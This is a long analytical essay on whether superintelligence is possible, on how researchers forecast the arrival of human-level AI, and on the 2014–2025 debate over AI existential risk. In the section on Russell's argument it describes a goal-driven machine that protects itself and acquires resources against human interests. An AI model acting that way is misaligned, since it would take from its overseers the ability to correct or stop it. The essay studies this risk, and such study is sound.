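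He also considers repairing the proof by arguing that people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, so their behaviour might include patterns as hard to learn as a code. But the data might also include their written working, which could make the patterns much easier to learn. And if a machine cannot predict a message in a secret code without the key, that does not make it less capable than people, because they cannot do it either.

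Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing AI systems fail to reach even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, and they cite many errors that people would not make. These errors are not enough to support the conclusion, because chatbots answer ordinary questions as a person might far more often than random strings of words would. The theorem concerns how fast the work grows as situations become more complex, so it is not refuted by success at today's level and cannot predict the level at which machines will fail.

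### Are people clever enough?

Walsh has suggested that even if superintelligence is physically possible, we might not be smart enough to build it. The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a more general distinction between problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction, however much it practises. Human brains also evolved, so there are probably ideas that no person can grasp, and the ones needed for superintelligence may be among them.

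Evolution is also the usual reply to this worry, since it produced human intelligence without being intelligent. But it was extremely wasteful. Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to simulate a billion years of the evolution of nervous systems in one year. Even the lower figure was about 300 trillion times what the fastest supercomputer of 2013 could perform. Engineers can avoid much of that computation because they can aim at intelligence, which evolution did not do, but nobody knows how much.

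People also have advantages that rats lack. They write down what they learn, so teenagers now study the calculus that Newton and Leibniz had to invent. And because they divide up work, thousands of specialists can together make a modern computer chip from raw materials, though probably no single person knows how. Dividing work extends human ability a long way, provided that people can break the problem into parts that individuals understand. If building a superintelligence requires an idea that nobody can divide up, adding more researchers will not help.

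People can achieve even more with tools. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements in their proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions on any flat map different colours. AlphaGo plays Go far better than the people who built it, which refutes the claim that nobody can make a machine cleverer than themselves in even one field. In both cases, though, people could define success exactly.

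If Good was right, people only have to build a machine good enough to take over the work. Chalmers finds it implausible that human ability runs out at exactly the point of creating human-level AI. That would be a strange coincidence, but any limit that kept people from building the first machine able to improve on itself would be enough to block this route to superintelligence.

### What the brain proves

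The failure of these impossibility proofs doesn't establish that superintelligence is possible, because something can be impossible long before anyone proves it. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. No such method exists, but nobody proved this until Pierre Wantzel did in 1837, more than two thousand years later.

The brain is much better evidence, at least for human-level intelligence. It shows that about 1.4 kilograms of matter, using some 20 watts, can have general intelligence. Anyone who denies that a machine could physically have it too must say that intelligence depends on living tissue or on something non-physical. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical. He sees little reason to think that this would prevent a machine from reproducing human behaviour, though he does not regard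 the matter as entirely settled. He sets aside the objection that such a machine might have no real understanding, because a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

The brain shows only that human-level intelligence is possible, just as a cheetah running at about 100 kilometres an hour does not show that an animal could run at 1,000. The case for a much higher level rests on Bostrom's comparison of brains with computers. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, and the brain must run on the energy in food and sends signals slowly. None of these limits applies to a computer. It would therefore be surprising if human intelligence were the highest that physics allows, although we cannot tell from this how much higher a machine could go.

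How far a superintelligence could surpass people probably differs from one field to another. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would allow about ten more doublings, and so extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence with the same measurements could not overcome this limit by thinking harder. Landgrebe and Smith's point about complex systems is strong here, and it may apply equally to forecasts of wars and markets, where even the best possible forecaster might do only a little better than the best people. Mathematics has no comparable limit. Gödel's theorem implies that no fixed set of axioms and rules can settle every question in arithmetic, so a better mathematician would always have more to prove.

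## Forecasting discoveries nobody yet knows how to make, 2010–2026

Mathematicians will prove new theorems in the next twenty years, but nobody can write out those proofs now. The philosopher Karl Popper used this kind of fact in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to argue that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". His argument seems to apply to forecasts of human-level AI, since building it may depend on ideas that no one has had.

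Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the argument with a conversation in the Stone Age. A man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and his friend asks what a wheel is. To explain, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so he invents the wheel.

Nobody can predict the full content of a discovery without making it. But the man could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and offered odds on it. Szilard described the element he needed by what it would do, without knowing which element it was or whether it existed. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing any of the inventions. Popper himself accepted some predictions about society, such as an economist's claim that certain conditions will lead to certain developments.

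His argument supports one premise of the too-distant-to-forecast view, that nobody can list the remaining steps to human-level AI if some of them are undiscovered ideas. But it doesn't show that all probability estimates are equally worthless. We have to look at people's track record and methods to find out whether they can judge such probabilities.

### The record of published predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old idea that forecasters expect human-level AI just before their own deaths, and found no sign of it. They reported that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and like those of predictions that had already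 failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake, which they acknowledged after AI Impacts noticed it. They had read one column of the spreadsheet as marking the experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people who worked specifically on human-level AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. That could mean they knew more, or that optimists choose to work on the problem.

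The sample was also narrow. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in a cleaned-up version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Muehlhauser suspects the forecasts cluster because people who have no idea when a technology will arrive feel that ten years is the soonest they can reasonably say, and that more than fifty is overconfident unless they can name a particular obstacle. Judging by eye from a chart of the forecasts, he thought the median date had moved later by about a year for every year that passed.

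He also noticed that when he changed someone's mind in conversation about part of the reasoning behind a forecast, such as how to extrapolate from decades when the field had little money, the date they predicted rarely changed. He concluded that the reasons people gave might not have produced their dates, and he suspected the same of his own forecast.

### What AI researchers expect

People who expect an advance soon are more likely to publish predictions, a bias that surveys avoid. Donald Michie conducted the earliest survey of AI forecasts in 1973, questioning British and American computer scientists. Almost all of them expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years, so they were more accurate than the famous optimists of the decade before.

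In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when human-level AI would exist (survey reposted as Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). The median dates were 2024 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2070 for a 90 per cent chance. But the answers for the 50 per cent date had a standard deviation of 110 years. The mean for the 90 per cent date was 2168, almost a century after the median, because a few people gave dates in the very distant future.

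AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences and in one journal when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. It asks others when machines could take over every occupation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the size of each sample. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the forecast dates from the latest survey.

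| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the latest survey it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

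Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, reported in 2017 that when researchers were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, their median answer was 40 years away. When others were asked for the chance within 40 years, their median answer was 30 per cent. AI Impacts assigns these wordings at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap. The gap means that many researchers have no settled probability in mind and work one out when asked.

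The change over time is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. The forecast date for machines to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so it was no longer receding as Muehlhauser's median had. It then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Part of the shift could come from a change in the sample, which AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023. But most of it probably reflects surprise at what the new systems could do.

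The 2042 figure has weaknesses of its own. About 10 per cent of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. The respondents also answered in December 2024, so they had seen none of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert on the panel predicts that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Portfolio reports that the median expert still expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

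In 2025 the institute also asked the panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. The question is much more precise than any about human-level AI, so vague definitions can explain little of that gap.

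None of these surveys asks directly whether human-level AI needs a breakthrough. The news outlet Cybernews asked this in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the poll, 52.4 per cent said that AGI requires a fundamental discovery, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so if all 103 answered both questions, at least 19 thought that AGI required a fundamental discovery and also that it already existed or would within five years. The poll is small, but it shows that some researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough do not think it is far off.

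### Treating each year as an attempt

A forecaster can also set aside researchers' opinions and ask how often comparable projects succeed. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which treats research since 1956 as a series of attempts, each of which either produces AGI or fails. He set the chance for the first attempt using several reference classes, including famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a scientific field has openly tried to build. One central value was 1 in 300 for the first year.

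Each failure lowers the estimate slightly. The calculation works as though researchers had already watched 300 imaginary attempts, one of them successful, before the real ones began. After *n* real failures they have watched 300 + *n* attempts with one success, so the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + *n*), and the chance of another failure is (299 + *n*)/(300 + *n*). The chance of *m* more failures in a row is

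(299 + *n*)/(300 + *n*) × (300 + *n*)/(301 + *n*) × … × (298 + *n* + *m*)/(299 + *n* + *m*).

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves

(299 + *n*)/(299 + *n* + *m*).

By the end of 2020 the field had failed 64 times. For the sixteen years to 2036, the formula gives a 363/379 chance of continued failure, or about 96 per cent, which leaves about 4 per cent for success. The chance of success rises to about 9 per cent with a starting probability of 1 in 100 and falls to about 1.5 per cent with 1 in 1,000.

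Davidson's published central estimate for 2036 is about 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent. This is higher than 4 per cent largely because he also counts attempts by the amount of work researchers do or the computing power they use. Both have grown quickly, so by these measures sixteen recent years contain many more attempts than sixteen early ones. For 2100, he gives 20 per cent, with a range from 5 to 35 per cent.

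The formula also helps settle how much the failed predictions of the 1960s should count against new ones. Someone who started with an estimate of 1 in 300 would lower it only to 1 in 364 after 64 failures. Someone who started with 1 in 20, roughly in line with Simon's twenty-year forecast, would lower it to 1 in 84, less than a quarter of the original figure. Decades without success are therefore strong evidence only against people who expected success quickly.

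Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. In a comment under a copy of it, one reader objects that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. The reader is right that there is no clear-cut first trial, because a year is an arbitrary unit of research and the answer changes with the unit. But calling the method useless goes too far, because even the top of Davidson's range is below one in five, and a much higher figure for 2036 would need other evidence to justify it.

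Another reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thinks its method gives dates that are too late. If the number of people asking when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. A person picked at random from this group should therefore expect AGI to arrive soon. But the same reasoning would have misled researchers in 1965, when the field was also growing fast.

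A more serious limitation is that the formula uses very little information. It counts 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, as a failure just like 1973. Davidson offers the result as a starting point that forecasters should revise based on what AI systems can do.

### Computing power as a yardstick

Computing power has a long and well-measured trend. Muehlhauser cites Carie Mullins's 2012 review of old technology forecasts, which found that extrapolating measured trends usually worked better than asking experts. Hans Moravec and others had estimated how much computation a brain does and worked out when a computer that powerful would become affordable. AI Impacts collected several such calculations in 2015. By one method, the hardware already cost about $3 an hour, while others estimated that it would not become affordable until as late as 2087.

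Muehlhauser placed very little weight on forecasts based on computing power. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software was the harder part. He wrote that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors. Forecasters who allowed extra years for software seemed to choose the number by instinct.

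Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computing power it would take to *find* the program by training a neural network, where earlier forecasters had asked how much it would take to run it. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Use biology to estimate how much computation the training would require with the methods of 2020.
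2. Reduce that figure each year as researchers find more efficient methods.
3. Estimate when somebody could afford what remains, given falling prices and growing budgets.

The first step is by far the most uncertain. Cotra took about 10¹⁵ operations a second as a central estimate for the brain. A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to become a fully trained adult, so a lifetime of learning comes to

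10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

But a baby's brain is already the product of evolution. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans performed about 10⁴¹ operations, 10¹⁷ times as many. If the computation a company can afford doubled every year, getting from the lower figure to the higher would take about 56 years. Her other four yardsticks gave figures in between, and she averaged across all six, with some weight on the chance that none of them was enough.

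The result was an even chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the date to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In a discussion published in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years for AI able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Two other forecasters in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, gave 4 years and 40 years, although all three knew the same trends.

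GPT-4 has already tested Cotra's lowest yardstick, the computation in a human lifetime. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, twenty times Cotra's figure, and it did not transform the world. Cotra had given that yardstick only 5 per cent of the weight. The higher ones are still untested, but all rest on the assumption that enough training will produce the missing abilities. If human-level AI needs what McCarthy called new fundamental ideas, the yardsticks can help estimate when the hardware will be ready, but not when someone will have those ideas.

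Newer forecasts still use computing power but try to tie it to measured performance. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. They estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) this needs. They had based that estimate on the length of programming task that AI systems can complete, but they concede that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any length would be. Their August forecasts had barely moved, but by November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

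### Waiting for several breakthroughs

Suppose that human-level AI needs three more breakthroughs, that researchers can start looking for each one only after making the one before, and that each takes 20 years on average. The three would then take 60 years on average, but the actual time may be much shorter or longer.

Suppose also that a breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year, however long people have been looking. The chance that all three arrive within *t* years is then

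1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2),

where *x* is *t* divided by the average wait for one breakthrough. For 20 years *x* is 1, and the chance is about 8 per cent. If each wait averages 10 years, *x* is 2, and the chance is 32 per cent. Halving the waits makes success within 20 years four times as likely.

| Breakthroughs still needed | Average wait for each | Chance of having all of them within 20 years |
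|---|---|---|
| One | 20 years | 63% |
| Two, in sequence | 20 years | 26% |
| Three, in sequence | 20 years | 8% |
| Three, in sequence | 10 years | 32% |
| Three, pursued at the same time | 20 years | 25% |

In the first three rows, the chance of finishing within the next 20 years rises from 8 to 26 per cent when the first breakthrough arrives, and to 63 per cent when the second does. A researcher who thought that ChatGPT had supplied one of the missing pieces was therefore right to move the forecast date much earlier in a single step.

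If nothing happens for ten years, the chance for the following 20 years is still 8 per cent, and the expected date is ten years later. In this example, a perfectly informed forecaster would keep predicting a breakthrough the same number of years away until it came, a pattern people often mock in forecasts of fusion or AI.

The assumptions do most of the work here. The example takes for granted that:

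- exactly three breakthroughs are missing
- researchers must make them in order
- everyone knows the average wait, and it stays the same
- a long search makes success neither more nor less likely
- a delay in one says nothing about delays in the others

All of these assumptions are doubtful. More money or better tools could shorten all three waits, and a general slump in the field could lengthen them. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs are missing or how long the average wait is. A forecaster who thinks the average is equally likely to be 10 or 20 years should give a 20 per cent chance of finishing within 20 years, halfway between the 32 per cent implied by a 10-year average and the 8 per cent implied by a 20-year average. That figure could be off by more than ten percentage points, but rounding it down to zero would still be wrong.

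### Will there be an agreed warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who doubt all such numbers and prefer to wait until human-level AI is visibly close will wait in vain. He begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

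Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, since many alarms are false, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too. He claims that no event will have this effect for human-level AI. There may be plenty of evidence that it is coming, but there will be no point at which experts agree that it is time to act and nobody looks foolish for doing so.

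At a conference that year, after a panel of prominent researchers had said that human-level AI was decades away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that no system would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun such as "they" refers to. The prediction came true, but only by months, since trained networks passed 90 per cent before the end of 2019. If specialists can barely predict two years of progress on a single test, their confidence about the next thirty years deserves little trust.

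In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace replied that people often act on gradually accumulating evidence without an alarm, and she doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky supposes. The surveys give her some support, since researchers' predicted dates moved a long way between 2022 and 2023, after one set of events that everybody saw.

They did not converge on one answer, however. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, more than a fifth of the researchers thought that AGI had already arrived, while 3.9 per cent thought that nobody could ever build it. The poll used a single definition, a system that at least matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the disagreement, which Yudkowsky had predicted, is not just about the meaning of the term.

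He acknowledges that even if he is right, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is near. If nobody would recognise a warning, the apparent lack of one is consistent with human-level AI being close or a century away. Ignorance in general supports neither early nor late dates. Suppose someone knows only that human-level AI will arrive between one year and a thousand years from now. If she treats every year as equally likely, the chance that it comes within ten years is about 1 per cent. If she instead treats every tenfold increase in the wait as equally likely (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000), the chance is 33 per cent. What she knows gives her no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

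Forecasters who take this seriously give very wide ranges. In 2015 Muehlhauser was 70 per cent confident that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away, and he admitted that if he forgot this answer and was asked again, he might well say 15 to 90. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. It leaves the remaining 25 per cent for later dates, partly because its writer might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

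## The public dispute of 2014–2025: what follows if success cannot be excluded

Someone who thinks human-level AI could arrive in a few years, much later or never still has to decide whether to do anything about it. From 2014, AI researchers and their critics argued in magazines, polls and podcasts, mostly about whether the possibility of superintelligence was a reason to act. Few claimed to know that it was impossible.

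### Killer drones and overpopulation on Mars

In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, published in November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to the mythology around AI, though not to the algorithms. He thought the belief that engineers are creating a new kind of being that will soon surpass people and run the world repeated some of the worst features of organised religion. He asked readers to imagine a cheap little drone that flies around killing people. He argued that society has to control such drones whether they are sent out by teenagers, terrorists or an AI system, and that talk of AI distracts people from doing so.

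Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, replied with the story of Rutherford and Szilard. He concluded that an expert's judgment that something is impossible may hold for only a few hours, whereas Rodney Brooks had suggested centuries. Szilard's idea, however, had to wait five more years for the discovery of fission. Russell admitted that none of this proved AI would end the world, but he thought a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough.

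AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's argument for that possibility. He worried about a machine's "ability to make high-quality decisions", whether or not it was conscious. Such a machine chooses the actions that best achieve the goal its designers gave it. If that goal leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine may do more damage. It will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Lanier's comparison misses this, because police can hope to outwit teenagers with drones but perhaps not a machine that plans better than they do.

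The following month, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two researchers explained why they wanted safety work to start early. They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically do, but thought making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known reply in March 2015. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The joke combines two claims, that the problem is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Even a town planner who was sure in 2015 that people would one day settle Mars could hardly have helped them, because she knew nothing about how they would live.

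### The AI100 panel

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project that assesses the field every five years. Its first report was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by a panel of seventeen experts that included Brooks and Oren Etzioni, the head of Paul Allen's AI institute. The panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They also warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder research on making it safe.

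Russell wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. He found it odd to defend AI by saying it would never reach its goal.

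He was right that the panel gave no argument for the claim, but he overstated it, because the panel wrote "probably" and was discussing the robots of films and novels. Nobody had asked the panel to study the limits of machine intelligence. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the project's oversight committee and the panel respectively, describe a report on eight areas of urban life that was meant to start conversations about how to shape and share the technology. One remark in an overview of life in a North American city is poor evidence about what physics or human ingenuity allows.

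### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, surveyed 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions, on Etzioni's behalf. It gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41 per cent) replied.

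| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

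The magazine then printed *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he was worried. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Müller and Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI scientists about the effects of human-level AI, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that these would be bad or extremely bad. But only 29 had replied, so that survey was weak evidence too.

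Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have run the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline goes too far in the other direction, because a person can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should use data to assess claims about the risk.

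The poll's design limits what either side can conclude from it. A fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60 per cent chance of it later would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who put the chance within 25 years at one in a million. Someone deciding whether to prepare needs to know which the fellows believed. The poll does show that twenty experienced researchers answered "never".

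### Russell's case in 2019

Russell gave his fullest answer to the sceptics in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in an article based on it. To those who said that superintelligence would never arrive, he replied, "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity." A homeowner who is sure that her house will never burn down may be right, but if she is wrong and uninsured, she will have to pay for a new one herself. Whether she should buy insurance still depends on the premium and on how likely a fire is. Similarly, Russell's warning is a reason not to rely on researchers failing, but it doesn't establish how much to spend in case they succeed.

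He thought Ng's comparison misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. A fairer comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. The investment in AI also helps answer Winfield's objection that nobody has reason to single out superintelligence from countless other possibilities. Money and talent do not guarantee success, as fusion power shows, but they make AI different from an invention that nobody is working on.

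Russell answered people who thought superintelligence possible but too far off to matter by comparing it to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He said a worldwide project to build a defence would begin at once, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take.

### What preparation has to be worth

In the inequality for deciding when to prepare, the average loss averted, *p* × *r* × *L*, has to exceed the cost *C*. Suppose that preparation would avert a tenth of the loss, and that the loss is a thousand times the cost of preparing. The average saving is then

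*p* × 0.1 × 1,000*C* = 100*p* × *C*.

| Chance of the loss, *p* | Average loss averted | Average gain after paying *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5*C* | 4*C* |
| 1% | 1*C* | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1*C* | −0.9*C* |
| 0.01% | 0.01*C* | −0.99*C* |

Preparing returns five times its cost if the probability of the event is 5 per cent, but only a hundredth of its cost if the probability is 0.01 per cent. The event is possible in both cases, so possibility alone is not enough to justify the expense. Russell's "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" could refer to any row of the table.

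The relevant probability is the chance of the loss, which is also lower than the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who says that every such scenario needs a long chain of events and fails if one of them does not happen. Suppose there are three events: somebody builds a superintelligence, its designers give it the wrong goal, and nobody corrects it. If each has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of disaster is 12.5 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.1 per cent. Shermer is right that the probabilities multiply, but someone still has to estimate them. There may also be several chains that lead to disaster, in which case the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

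### Pinker's gerbils

In June 2020 the psychologist Steven Pinker debated Russell on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. Pinker attacked the idea that extinction would be so bad that its probability hardly matters. He said this reasoning would apply to anything logically possible, including the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death.

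The inequality shows why he is right. Preparation breaks even when

*p* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

If *r* is 0.1 and *L* is a thousand times *C*, the break-even chance is one in a hundred. If *L* is a billion times *C*, it is one in a hundred million. If *L* is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any expense, whether the argument is about gerbils or AI.

Preparation can also do harm, which makes arguments from tiny probabilities even less useful. Pinker's examples were nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he thought people had abandoned or over-regulated out of exaggerated fear. Let *q* be the chance that preparing for superintelligence causes a loss as large as the one it is supposed to prevent, perhaps by delaying an AI system that would have stopped a pandemic. The average gain is then

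(*p* × *r* − *q*) × *L* − *C*.

If *p* × *r* is around one in a billion, nobody can tell whether *q* is larger or smaller than that. The comparison matters more when *L* is larger, but it is just as hard to make.

Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding billions of killer gerbils, people would want to ask whether this was a good idea. The reply works because it uses what people are doing as evidence that *p* is much higher for AI than for gerbils. A bare possibility does not provide such evidence.

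Pinker also doubted that anyone would build the machines in these stories. Engineers do not design a car only to go as fast as possible; they also give it brakes and a steering wheel. He thought giving an untested machine one crude goal and control of the planet's infrastructure was too obviously stupid to need a warning. Russell answered that a longer list of goals would still leave things out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

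Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, who had likewise said that only someone very stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and release it worldwide. Russell asked about systems that choose what people see to maximize clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had dropped that objective years ago because it was the wrong one. This is Russell's account, but it counts against Pinker's confidence that engineers will notice such mistakes before a system is in use.

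Pinker's objection about priorities is harder to answer. He worried that clever people were misdirecting a limited "worry budget" that should go to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. A project that returns five times its cost is still a poor choice if the same money would return twentyfold elsewhere. Russell replied that biologists had thought hard about how to keep synthetic biology from producing new diseases, and that doing the same for AI did not mean stopping work on the climate. Russell's reply is persuasive while only a few people work on a problem, because the first researchers usually find the most useful things to do, but it would not justify unlimited spending on AI safety.

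The two men disagreed more about what to do than about the future. Russell said that superintelligence was not imminent and would require major breakthroughs, but he was reasonably confident that it would arrive by the end of the century. He did not think it particularly plausible that it would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings and a strong response to them. But he thought nobody could prevent a failure without first discussing it.

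### Odds that nobody can check

The dispute reached a much wider public in 2023. As Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that March asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. To act on this, governments needed some idea of how large the risk was.

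In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of human extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters can offer only personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think cannot justify restrictions on people who reasonably reject it.

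They drew on a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting more ordinary events. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. If *r* is 0.1 and *L* is 1,000*C*, preparing returns 3 times its cost using the experts' median, but only 0.38 times its cost using the superforecasters'.

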